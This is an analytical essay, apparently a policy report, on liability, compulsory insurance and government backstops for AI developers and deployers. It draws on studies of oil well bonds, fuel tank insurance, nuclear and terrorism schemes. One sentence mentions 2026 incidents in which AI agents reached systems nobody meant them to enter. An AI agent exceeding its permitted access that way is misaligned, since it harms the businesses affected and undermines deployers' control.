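Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a capital requirement when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but may be worse when they cannot. But if investors want the 8% extra return used in the earlier pricing examples, another $750 million of capital would cost the deployer $60 million a year, far more than the $2 million of harm it is expected to cause. Capital requirements therefore suit large developers, which already have the money, better than small deployers.

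Compulsory insurance can also correct developers' optimism about risk. Trout suggests that the developers most willing to race ahead probably underestimate the danger most. An insurer has less reason to share their optimism, because it pays if they are wrong. Weil would use compulsory insurance in place of a simple licence. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could release the model only if it found an insurer willing to sell that cover or investors willing to provide the capital.

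Weil would increase the required cover as models gain dangerous abilities. The same idea could apply to deployers, whose guarantee would grow with their agent's autonomy. If an agent can pay suppliers up to $1 million a day without approval, and the deployer would notice a problem within three days, the guarantee might be $3 million. An agent that can send software to 3,000 businesses might need $1.5 billion. The deployer could avoid most of that cost by having a person approve each update, which is the precaution the law is meant to encourage. But the agents in the 2026 incidents reached systems nobody meant them to enter, so a guarantee based only on an agent's intended permissions would sometimes be too small.

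Residual liability would make other developers pay for damage that remained after a company's own money and insurance ran out. Suppose ten developers each have to carry $5 billion of cover, and one of them causes a $14 billion accident and goes bankrupt. The other nine would split the remaining $9 billion, paying $1 billion each. They would have a strong reason to stop a reckless rival, if they could find out what it was doing. But they might object to paying for an accident they could not have prevented, and the rival would have little reason to care about damage above $5 billion. The required cover therefore has to be large enough to make each developer careful even without pressure from the others.

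An industry *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders, could organise this. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, prefers a mutual to the captive insurers that big companies set up for themselves, because a captive is not independent of its parent and does nothing for other companies. A mutual could also pay for safety work that helps everyone. In the earlier example, no single firm would develop a $3 million test that saved ten firms a total of $5.5 million, but a mutual that insured all ten would. If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would have the government require them to buy cover from a joint pool run by insurers.

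Shavell adds that such requirements tend to be undesirable when only a firm's own customers are at risk, because those customers already give it a reason to be careful.

### Can courts estimate a one-in-a-million chance?

Punitive damages depend on a probability that nobody can measure directly. Two experts might honestly disagree, with one telling a jury that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million and the other saying it was one in 100,000. The extra damages in the example would be $100 million under the first estimate and $1 billion under the second.

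Weil would have experts break the estimate of catastrophic risk into parts. For each way a model could cause a catastrophe, they would use tests to estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so and the chance that, if capable, it would. If those were 1% and one in 10,000, the combined chance would be one in a million. Juries would add up the chances for the different routes and judge what a reasonable developer would have estimated before the release, without knowing about the accident. This would make the experts' disagreement easier to examine, but the chance that a capable model would cause a catastrophe would still be largely a guess.

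Weil also replies that regulators have to make such estimates too, but earlier and with less information, which is a good answer to anyone who prefers regulation. He adds that juries don't need to be precise as long as their errors balance out, because companies respond to the average award they expect.

This second reply fails when a company cannot pay the larger awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $10 million or $190 million. The average award is $100 million, which is the correct amount, but a company with $100 million would pay either $10 million or $100 million, an average of $55 million. Random errors therefore reduce what a judgment-proof company expects to pay, even if juries are right on average.

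A legislature could reduce the variation by setting a formula for damages in advance. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed damages that rise with the number of warning signs in an accident, such as an AI system that improves itself. Weil considers Hanson's formula arbitrary and doubts that it would limit juries' discretion as much as intended, because many of the signs are matters of degree. He accepts that a legislature could enact a better formula. A simple formula would be less accurate than a perfect jury, but companies could plan for it and insurers could use it to set premiums.

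### What if the awards are capped or uninsurable?

Most of Weil's awards would probably not survive under current American law. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and constitutional limits make them reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In Weil's drug-trial example, each victim would receive 200 times the ordinary compensation. There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened.

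Weil concedes that courts are unlikely to change these rules. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for cases where wrongdoers escape a lawsuit, but courts did not adopt the idea. Weil thinks legislation is more promising, partly because companies would have advance warning from a clear statute, which might satisfy the constitutional requirement of fair notice. But no legislature can remove a constitutional limit, so the size of the awards would remain uncertain until a court ruled on an award.

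Some American states also forbid insurance against punitive damages. This could be an advantage with rich developers because, as Shavell notes, a risk-averse company that cannot insure may take more care when more of its own money is at risk. But a small company can lose no more than it has. If a firm with $50 million faced a 1% chance of a $100 million award, it would expect to pay at most $500,000, half of the $1 million risk it creates. If it had to buy insurance that covered the whole award, a fair premium would be $1 million. A law that adopted Weil's proposal should therefore allow insurance for these damages, and probably require it for companies that could not pay them.

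Even then, companies would not pay in full for the largest risks. Weil said in 2024 that insurance policies tended to cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper had assumed that companies could insure losses of up to $1 trillion. If a company can pay at most $10 billion with insurance, and one deployment in 100 leads to an accident that reveals the risk, courts can make it pay an average of at most $100 million per deployment for the risk of catastrophe. That equals the expected loss from a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. A company that took a larger risk would pay no more. Weil's proposal works best for moderate chances of catastrophe, and the most reckless projects would need a fee in advance or a ban.

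### Would small firms be shut out?

Requiring companies to hold insurance or capital favours those that already have money. Trout warns that if large AI companies insure themselves, smaller competitors could face exorbitant premiums or have no cover.

The rules are partly meant to shut out some firms. With full insurance and the $400,000 check, the $50 million deployer would pay about $1.4 million a year for its agents' risks. If the agents earn it only $1 million, as in the earlier example, it would and should stop using them. If they earn $3 million, it can afford the insurance. Shavell argues that firms, unlike individuals, don't need to have the money already, because they can borrow against future profits.

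This defence assumes a fair premium. For failures that share one cause, the premium in the earlier pricing example was 8.9 times the expected loss. At that rate, insuring the $1 million of expected harm that remains after the check would cost $8.9 million, so agents that earned $3 million would have to stop operating. Insurers might not offer such a small firm $2 billion of cover at any price, in which case the insurance requirement would effectively ban the agents.

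Trout's exclusive liability would help small deployers, because only the developer would need catastrophe cover. It would be harder on small developers. Trout notes that other scholars expect a few companies to dominate the industry anyway, but that is a weak answer for anyone who wants more competition. A mutual open to every developer would do more for small developers, and Weil's sliding scale would spare firms whose models could not do much harm.

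### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A judgment against a foreign developer may be worthless if it has no assets in the victims' country. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, also expects strict rules to push some AI development to countries with weaker ones. Companies have responded this way before. In 1990, when the United States was about to remove limits on liability for oil spills, Shell and another oil company announced that they would cut shipments to the country in their own vessels.

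Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but admits that one between the United States and China may not be feasible. A government could act alone by barring companies from selling or using a foreign model unless its developer had posted a guarantee in the country. That would work for a model that customers reach through the developer's own service, because the government can order companies to stop using that service.

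It would work less well for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The developer may not know who is using it and cannot withdraw it after an accident, so an insurer would struggle to estimate how much harm it might do. If terrorists used a modified model to build a biological weapon, Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable. But publishing a model can also cause harm less directly, by helping rivals catch up and leading the whole industry to take less care. No court could trace a later accident back to the decision to publish, so he accepts that open-weight models may need direct regulation.

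Exclusive liability is especially risky here, because the victims' only defendant might be a company they cannot reach. The law could make the deployer liable instead whenever the developer had not posted a guarantee. Shavell describes a similar approach, in which the law holds a contractor or lender responsible for harm caused by a firm that cannot pay. A deployer that chose a free foreign model would have to insure against the model's risks, so the model would no longer look as cheap. But this rule would not reach a criminal who ran the model at home, or a small deployer that ignored the law.

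## Does compulsory insurance make firms safer?

Compulsory insurance has reduced accidents in some industries, mostly where accidents were common and insurers could tell which firms were careful. The best evidence comes from *natural experiments*, in which a change in the law affects some firms but not similar ones. Economists have studied such changes at factories, oil wells and petrol stations. None of these studies involved AI, or accidents nearly as rare as the $2 billion failure in the earlier example.

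### What firms do when they can avoid the bill

Compulsory insurance is meant for firms that could not pay for the harm they cause, so it matters whether such firms take less care. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested this using *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court ruling on who pays to clean up polluted land when a subsidiary is insolvent. Some federal appeals courts had made the parent company pay if it could control the subsidiary. The Supreme Court decided that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents new protection only in some parts of the country, because courts elsewhere had already applied a similarly narrow rule.

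Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to plants in the other regions. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment. Instead, the plants cut production-related measures against pollution, such as modifying equipment, by 15% to 17%. The changes were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts.

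The effect is real but modest, which suggests that regulation and other pressures kept most precautions in place. The study measured steady pollution rather than sudden accidents, and it tested liability rather than insurance. It does point to a loophole, since a rich company could run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. Any insurance requirement for AI agents would therefore have to ensure that the subsidiary itself has enough cover.

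### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Texas passed a law in 2001 that extended a bond requirement to all oil and gas operators. A bond is a financial company's promise to pay the state if an operator does not clean up its wells. Unlike an insurer, the company then tries to recover the money from the operator, as AssuredPartners' *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators* explains. An operator with a bond therefore still has a reason to be careful, whereas an insured operator can leave much of the loss with its insurer.

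Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas's administrative records to measure the law's effects. Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not yet need them.

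Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left the market that year, compared with about 17% the year before. The exit rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Small firms that remained produced about 5% less once they had bonds. The price of a bond depended on an operator's safety record and its ability to pay for damage. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

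Environmental outcomes also improved. Departing firms left 65% fewer *orphan wells* (unplugged wells with no solvent owner) per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%, with a clear drop among small operators and no meaningful change among large ones. One would expect this difference if the bonds caused the improvement, because large firms could already pay for their damage.

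*Blowouts*, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69%. This figure is less reliable because it compares Texas before and after the law, and Boomhower could not accurately match blowouts to individual firms. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%. Given the standard error, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 97%.

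Bonds did not permanently solve the problem of orphan wells. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One reason may be that owners can sell old wells to firms that are unlikely to plug them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not been sold, and the gap was largest for wells sold to small firms. Some sales have an innocent explanation, since a small firm with low costs can keep a low-producing well running for longer. But the pattern is also consistent with large firms selling wells to escape the clean-up bill, which a bond prevents only if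 it covers the cost of the work.

### Fuel tanks and the price of cover

The Texas study compares firms that had to provide a guarantee with firms that did not. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines firms that all had cover but paid for it in different ways.

In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. They needed at least $1 million of cover for each incident. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds, financed mainly by fuel taxes. An owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting.

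By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. It also charged 10% to 20% more after a leak.

Those prices were high enough to change decisions. For a station with three single-walled tanks that are 25 years old, replacing the tanks would cut premiums by about $3,300 a year. Waiting another year would save the owner about $2,700 in financing costs, on the assumptions of Yin and colleagues, so replacing them now would be cheaper. Under a public fund with a flat fee, the owner would wait, because replacing the tanks early would not reduce the cost of cover.

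Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were phasing out old tanks, but they fell most in Michigan:

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois (public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana (public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did. Across some 26,000 sites, that comes to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, the saving was about $400 million.

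This calculation probably overstates the effect of private insurance, because Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks and so had more room to improve. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 rather than 2.56. By that comparison, private insurance still prevented a large number of leaks, about 2,000.

About half of the extra improvement came from sites that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from closures. Owners in Michigan did not close a larger share of sites than owners in Illinois, but the ones they closed had been more likely to leak. Yin and colleagues had no direct records of precautions such as pressure tests, so they infer greater care from the falling leak rate and the number of old tanks that owners removed. Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks, but this seems unlikely because inspectors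 visited often and the fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day.

The study's main weakness is that only one state, Michigan, changed its policy, so something else that changed there in the same years could have affected the result. The study covers about 236,000 tanks, but its narrow margins of error allow only for mistakes in the records, not for this possibility. Nine other states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues urged researchers to repeat the study there.

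The public funds had another weakness besides their flat fees. They could refuse to pay owners who had broken the safety rules, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that the funds did not necessarily refuse, because that would leave the pollution in the ground. A private insurer can more easily refuse to cover a bad tank in the first place. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) also argue, on theoretical grounds, that insurance can influence small firms that ignore safety rules and escape fines through bankruptcy.

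### Prevention or damage control?

Some legal scholars think insurance could partly replace regulation. *Outsourcing Regulation*, a 2012 law review article, argues that insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting the information needed to set safety standards and at rewarding firms that meet them.

Sceptics reply that insurers mostly limit a problem that insurance itself creates. Suppose an uninsured deployer has a 1% yearly chance of an accident. Once insured, it takes less care, and the chance rises to 2%. The insurer then demands better safeguards, which reduce it to 1.5%. The insurer can truthfully say that it cut the risk by a quarter, but the risk is still 50% higher than it was without insurance.

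An insurer also has easier ways to protect its profits than making customers safer. It can raise the premium, exclude the worst risks or lower the policy limit, as many insurers are now doing with AI, but these measures don't reduce the danger itself. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two sceptics whom Trout answers in an essay, think liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage AI companies to reduce safety risks.

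Trout accepts that insurance can make firms careless, but argues that it can still reduce harm when firms took too little care to begin with. The $50 million deployer from the earlier example already ignores almost all of the $2 billion loss it might cause, so insurance can hardly make it more careless, and a premium that depended on its safeguards could give it a reason to improve them. A rich developer that expects to pay for its own accidents already has a strong incentive to take care, which insurance could weaken.

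The natural experiments do not fully settle this dispute, but they give stronger evidence for making firms face a price that reflects their risk than for insurance itself. Michigan's fuel tank owners had cover both before and after 1995, so that study shows that premiums based on risk work better than a flat fee, not that insured firms are safer than uninsured ones. The Texas study does compare firms with and without a guarantee, but the guarantee was a bond, which, unlike insurance, leaves the firm owing the money.

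### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the existing product most similar to insurance for AI agents. It is now profitable, and its insurers have become more demanding. Trout reports that they once relied on long annual questionnaires but now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. They have also largely agreed on which safeguards to require, including *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

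Profit is poor evidence of prevention, though. Insurers track their *loss ratio*, which is claims as a share of premiums. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims, a loss ratio of 70%. It could improve that figure in three ways:

| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its prices and keeps its customers | $200 million | $70 million | 35% | None |
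| Drops the riskiest fifth of its customers, who caused half the claims | $80 million | $35 million | 44% | None, unless those customers improve |
| Requires safeguards that halve the cost of claims | $100 million | $35 million | 35% | Successful attacks fall or do less damage |

The wide gap in loss ratios between the best and worst cyber insurers, which Trout and colleagues cite in favour of careful underwriting, is weak evidence that insurers make their customers safer. The best insurers may have prevented attacks, but they may equally have chosen safer customers or charged more. The same doubt applies to the German survey of insured companies. A better test would compare companies that only just met an insurer's security requirements with similar companies that only just failed to meet them.

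Insurers prevent more harm by turning away risky customers when insurance is compulsory. A company that cannot get cyber insurance can usually keep operating without it, and criminals can still attack it, so the refusal protects only the insurer. But a Texas driller that could not get a bond had to leave the industry, and a Michigan owner who could not insure a leaking tank had to replace or close it. If the law required deployers of AI agents to hold cover, an insurer's refusal would likewise take a dangerous agent out of use.

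Liability insurers can make safety worse. According to Trout, after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might help someone prove negligence. This may reduce the insurer's payout, but the company does not learn how to prevent the next attack. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making liability clearer, so that hiding the facts no longer saves money. Under strict liability, for instance, evidence of carelessness would matter much less.

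### Nuclear plants, fires and factories

Nuclear power is the most relevant precedent for catastrophic risk. American nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and help to accredit operators. By the 1970s, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 *reactor-years* (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' estimate roughly right and the government's far too optimistic. Since the 1970s, serious safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold while plants have produced more energy.

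It is hard to say how much of that fall insurers caused, because every American plant also has a federal regulator and no comparable group of plants went without insurance. The insurers' good estimate shows that they understood the risk, which is necessary but not sufficient for reducing it.

Nuclear insurers offer premium discounts of up to about 40% for good safety. These could be a strong incentive, depending on how much cover a plant has to buy. For the $50 million deployer in the example, a fair premium for $50 million of cover would be about $50,000 a year. A 40% discount would save $20,000, far too little to pay for the $400,000 check. If the law required $2 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $2 million and the same discount would save $800,000, so the deployer would buy the check.

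When Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, its fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, so its owner gains only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains most of it. Ben-Shahar points out in *Outsourcing regulation* that insurers can also judge buildings better than most buyers can.

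Insurers now use rating schedules to turn facts about buildings and local fire services into scores. A town that enforces its building code or improves its fire service can earn a better score, which can lower its residents' premiums. Trout and colleagues want a similar schedule for AI agents. It could give points for limiting payments or requiring human approval of deletions, and insurers could use it before they had many claims to learn from. But a schedule is useful only if the precautions it rewards work. Engineers know why brick resists fire better than wood, but they know much less about which safeguards will stop an agent from behaving in a new and dangerous way.

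In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries even if they had not been careless, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Trout credits better technology as well as safer practices, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the insurers contributed. The histories of nuclear power and fire insurance have the same limitation, so all three are weaker evidence than the studies of Texas and Michigan.

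### Which conditions hold for AI agents?

Trout has collected cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they failed to, and concludes that the result depends on the setting. Michigan's fuel tanks had almost everything in their favour. AI agents share some of those advantages when they make everyday mistakes, but few when they cause a catastrophe:

| Condition | Fuel tanks in Michigan | Everyday agent failures | Catastrophic agent failures |
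|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are common enough to learn from | Yes: more than six leaks a year per 100 sites before 1995 | Yes, if insurers collect the data | No |
| Insurers can see the precautions | Yes: the age and material of each tank | Partly: permissions and backups, but not how the model will behave | Partly, for the same reason |
| Premiums reward precautions | Yes: a tenfold range | Possible, using tests and claims | Only if insurers trust expert judgement |
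| Cover is large enough | Yes: $1 million, when an average clean-up cost $125,000 | Usually | No: specialist policies pay up to about $50 million |
| Firms cannot operate without cover | Yes | No | No |

A law could change the last row of the table and, within the limits of what insurers can afford, the row above it, but it could not make catastrophes common enough to learn from. The blowouts in the Texas study happened about once a year for every ten active drilling rigs, so they are weak evidence about an accident with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year.

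Precautions also last longer in fuel tanks than in AI agents. One type of double-walled tank comes with a 30-year warranty against corrosion, so what an insurer learns from one inspection stays useful for decades. A deployer can change an agent's model or permissions in an afternoon, so an insurer would need to monitor the agent continuously, as cyber insurers now do with their customers' systems, or require the deployer to report every important change.

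The fuel tank results are a reasonable guide for everyday failures. Insurers could learn within a few years whether agents with spending limits cause fewer claims, and charge less for them if they do. The benefit might still be small where deployers already pay for their own mistakes and so have good reason to prevent them.

The case that compulsory insurance helps prevent catastrophes rests mainly on nuclear power. Trout argues that insurers have a particularly strong reason to study and prevent very large losses, because pooling many policies does little to protect insurers from them. But insurers can also avoid these losses by refusing to sell cover, and most are unwilling to insure AI catastrophes today. Nuclear insurers also had only a small number of plants to inspect, whereas thousands of companies deploy agents.

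Compulsory cover could still help when insurers cannot measure how careful a firm is. Trout points out that even a crude premium, based on how widely a company uses its agents, would make taking more risk more expensive. The deployer in the faulty-update example might respond by giving fewer agents the power to publish software. An insurer could also offer a lower price if a person approved every update. It would not need a record of past disasters to confirm that this safeguard existed, but it would still have to guess how large the discount should be.

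## Should governments cover the largest losses?

The United States has public schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism, which private insurers would not cover alone. Most proposals for AI copy one or the other. The terrorism scheme is a *backstop*, a government commitment to pay losses above a set level. The nuclear scheme limits what companies owe and leaves Congress to decide after an accident how to cover losses above that limit.

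### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear plant owners owe the public after an accident and arranges the money to pay claims up to that cap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, which it buys from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this cover.

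If the damage exceeds $500 million, every plant owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor. The scheme includes 95 reactors, so this second layer comes to about $15 billion. Owners pay only after an accident, through what the Congressional Research Service (2025) calls "retrospective premiums". If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to just over $16 billion.

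A reactor owner that causes an accident would probably lose its plant, but neighbours' claims would cost it at most $166 million for each reactor it owns, on top of its insurance. The other owners would owe the same amount per reactor for its mistake, so they have good reason to watch it.

For losses above $16 billion, the Act commits Congress only to decide whether victims need more relief. It does not guarantee any particular sum, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer. Until Congress votes, victims cannot collect the rest from anyone, because the Act caps the owner's liability.

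Claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island used only the first layer, which was then $140 million. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

The cap is an implicit subsidy, because owners pay nothing for damage above it. Trout and colleagues note that the scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue, but that is a poor measure of a protection that nobody has yet needed. A better measure is the expected damage above the cap. If the worst accident would cost $100 billion, about $83.7 billion of that is above the cap, and the yearly subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is:

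| Yearly chance for each reactor | Subsidy per reactor | Subsidy for 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $840,000 | $80 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $84,000 | $8 million |

The subsidy could therefore be anywhere from less than a tenth to almost eight times what a site pays for its insurance. The subsidy in an AI scheme with a similar cap would be at least as hard to estimate.

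### Terrorism

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $45 billion, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). Insurers realised they lacked the data to price another attack, and many excluded terrorism from their policies or charged far more to cover it. Banks often lend only to businesses that have terrorism cover, and Trout writes that its disappearance halted major construction projects and commercial flights. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002 as a temporary solution.

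The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains how the scheme divides losses. The Treasury pays only if it certifies that an attack was terrorism and caused more than $5 million of losses, and if the year's losses from such attacks exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. Neither the Treasury nor the insurers owe anything for total insured losses above $100 billion.

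If an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and an attack costs it $2 billion, the insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1.8 billion, for a total of $560 million. The Treasury pays the other $1.44 billion.

The Treasury charges nothing for this promise in advance, but it can recover its payments later. If the industry's losses are below a set threshold, the Treasury must collect 140% of what it paid through surcharges on commercial insurance policies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* explains. In the example, businesses across the country would pay about $2 billion, although most had not been attacked. Sartain (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, testimony for the broker Marsh, estimated the threshold at $53.9 billion. For payments above it, the Treasury may choose whether to recover anything,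 so taxpayers are most exposed to the largest attacks.

This design protects insurers well when a disaster hits a few of them, but less well when it hits them all. If a $100 billion loss fell evenly across the industry, insurers would owe their full deductibles, about $53.9 billion, plus a fifth of the rest, for a total of roughly $63 billion. Trout and colleagues expect private cover to run out at $50 billion. A shared failure of AI agents would probably spread losses across insurers more like this than like an attack on one city.

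The scheme will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Carrier Management, 2026). The Senate unanimously passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September, but the two bills differ (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). By early December, there was no report that the president had signed a final version.

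Congress has renewed the scheme four times. The government's auditor, GAO, found that each renewal up to 2015 reduced the government's exposure, partly by raising the deductible from 7% of premiums to 20%. But GAO warned that ending the scheme could seriously disrupt the insurance market. A lapse in January 2015, when renewal came 12 days late, gave some idea of how (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* describes how exclusions that insurers had already filed with regulators took effect automatically, without notice to customers. If an AI backstop lapsed, the AI exclusions that insurers have already filed could remove cover just as quickly.

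In a footnote, Trout and colleagues call the terrorism scheme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, but they give no estimate of the effect's size. No certified attack has ever triggered the scheme, so there are no claims to study. Terrorism insurance also leaves less room for moral hazard than AI insurance would, because the owner of an office tower can strengthen it but has little influence over whether terrorists attack, while an AI developer controls much of the risk it creates. The petrol station funds described earlier are probably a better guide, since leaks fell most in Michigan, where risk-based premiums replaced a flat fee.

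### Proposals for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal would make the state the insurer of last resort for AI developers. The state would cover losses that private insurers could not, in return for the compulsory fee described earlier.

Trout and colleagues propose a *coverage tower*, in which each layer pays only after a loss has exhausted the layer below it. Private money would fund the lower layers, and the government would pay the excess. Trout and colleagues prefer the nuclear scheme to TRIA as a model, partly because the nuclear scheme gave private insurers the confidence to take on more risk while keeping power companies accountable.

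CSIS also favours the nuclear model, but wants Congress to introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers are excluding. CSIS suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It attributes those figures to Trout and colleagues, who give similar figures for nuclear plants but call the proportions of their AI tower illustrative. CSIS also reports that China is building a national reserve for AI insurance, backed by state-controlled insurers, but does not want the United States to copy that system.

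The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about the insurability of AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that its backstop would then never pay out and would cost nothing. But the backstop could do harm even if nobody ever claimed on it, because developers may take risks that they would otherwise have avoided.

A backstop also needs a clear trigger. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. They settled the $1.4 billion dispute in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear it. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the loss must be and who certifies it.

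TRIA covers cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, but its definition requires somebody to have acted to coerce the public or influence the government. That would exclude AI accidents, such as an agent disabling a power grid by mistake. TRIA avoids some litigation by barring court appeals against the Treasury's decision. The House bill would prevent certification if the Treasury had not decided within 90 days of announcing its review. After an AI disaster, investigators might need longer than that to establish which model or deployer caused it.

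### A $100 billion loss

If an AI scheme used the same amounts as the nuclear one, it would divide a $100 billion loss like this:

| Source of money | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $0.5 billion | 0.5% |
| Contributions from the whole industry | $15.0 billion | 15.0% |
| The 5% surcharge | $0.8 billion | 0.8% |
| Congress, if it votes to pay | $83.7 billion | 83.7% |

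Under Trout and colleagues' plan, the government would have promised in advance to pay that last amount. A scheme with these proportions would therefore leave taxpayers with most of the cost of a catastrophe.

AI developers could pay much more than this. If ten developers replaced the 95 reactors, each would owe about $1.6 billion. If insurers and developers split the whole $100 billion in the same ratio, insurers would pay about $3.1 billion in total and each developer about $9.7 billion. Anthropic alone had about $131 billion on hand, by the earlier estimate. Smaller developers could not afford an equal share, so contributions would have to depend on something like how widely customers use each developer's models.

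A promise to pay later is also riskier in AI than in nuclear power. Power companies have fairly steady income from selling electricity, while AI developers depend more on investors, who might pull out after a disaster and leave the developers unable to pay. An AI scheme should therefore require developers to set aside at least part of the money beforehand.

### Mutual insurers

Trout proposes a mutual owned by the developers, which could organise the industry's layer of cover. Its members would have a reason to share good practices and split the cost of safety research. American law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, but a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

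Trout and colleagues point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual they consider critical to the nuclear industry's self-regulation. But it is an imperfect precedent for catastrophic liability because it insures the plants themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to hold at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site, mainly so that they can make a damaged reactor safe, and the mutual is the only company that provides it. Compensation for the public comes from ordinary insurers and retrospective premiums.

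Shipowners' clubs are a closer match because they cover harm to other people. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes them as a model for AI. British shipowners founded the first in 1855, after a new law exposed them to claims that ordinary insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. Each club pays claims of up to $10 million alone and shares larger ones with the others. For 2025–26, the clubs' joint reinsurance covered claims of up to $3.1 billion, and agreements among members raised the limit to about $9 billion.

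The clubs have a lot of power over their members because a ship can hardly trade without this kind of insurance. According to CSIS, the United States and its European allies sharply reduced Iran's oil exports in 2012 by denying tankers this cover, which nearly all major oil ports require. A mutual for AI developers would have similar power only if the law or the developers' customers required its cover.

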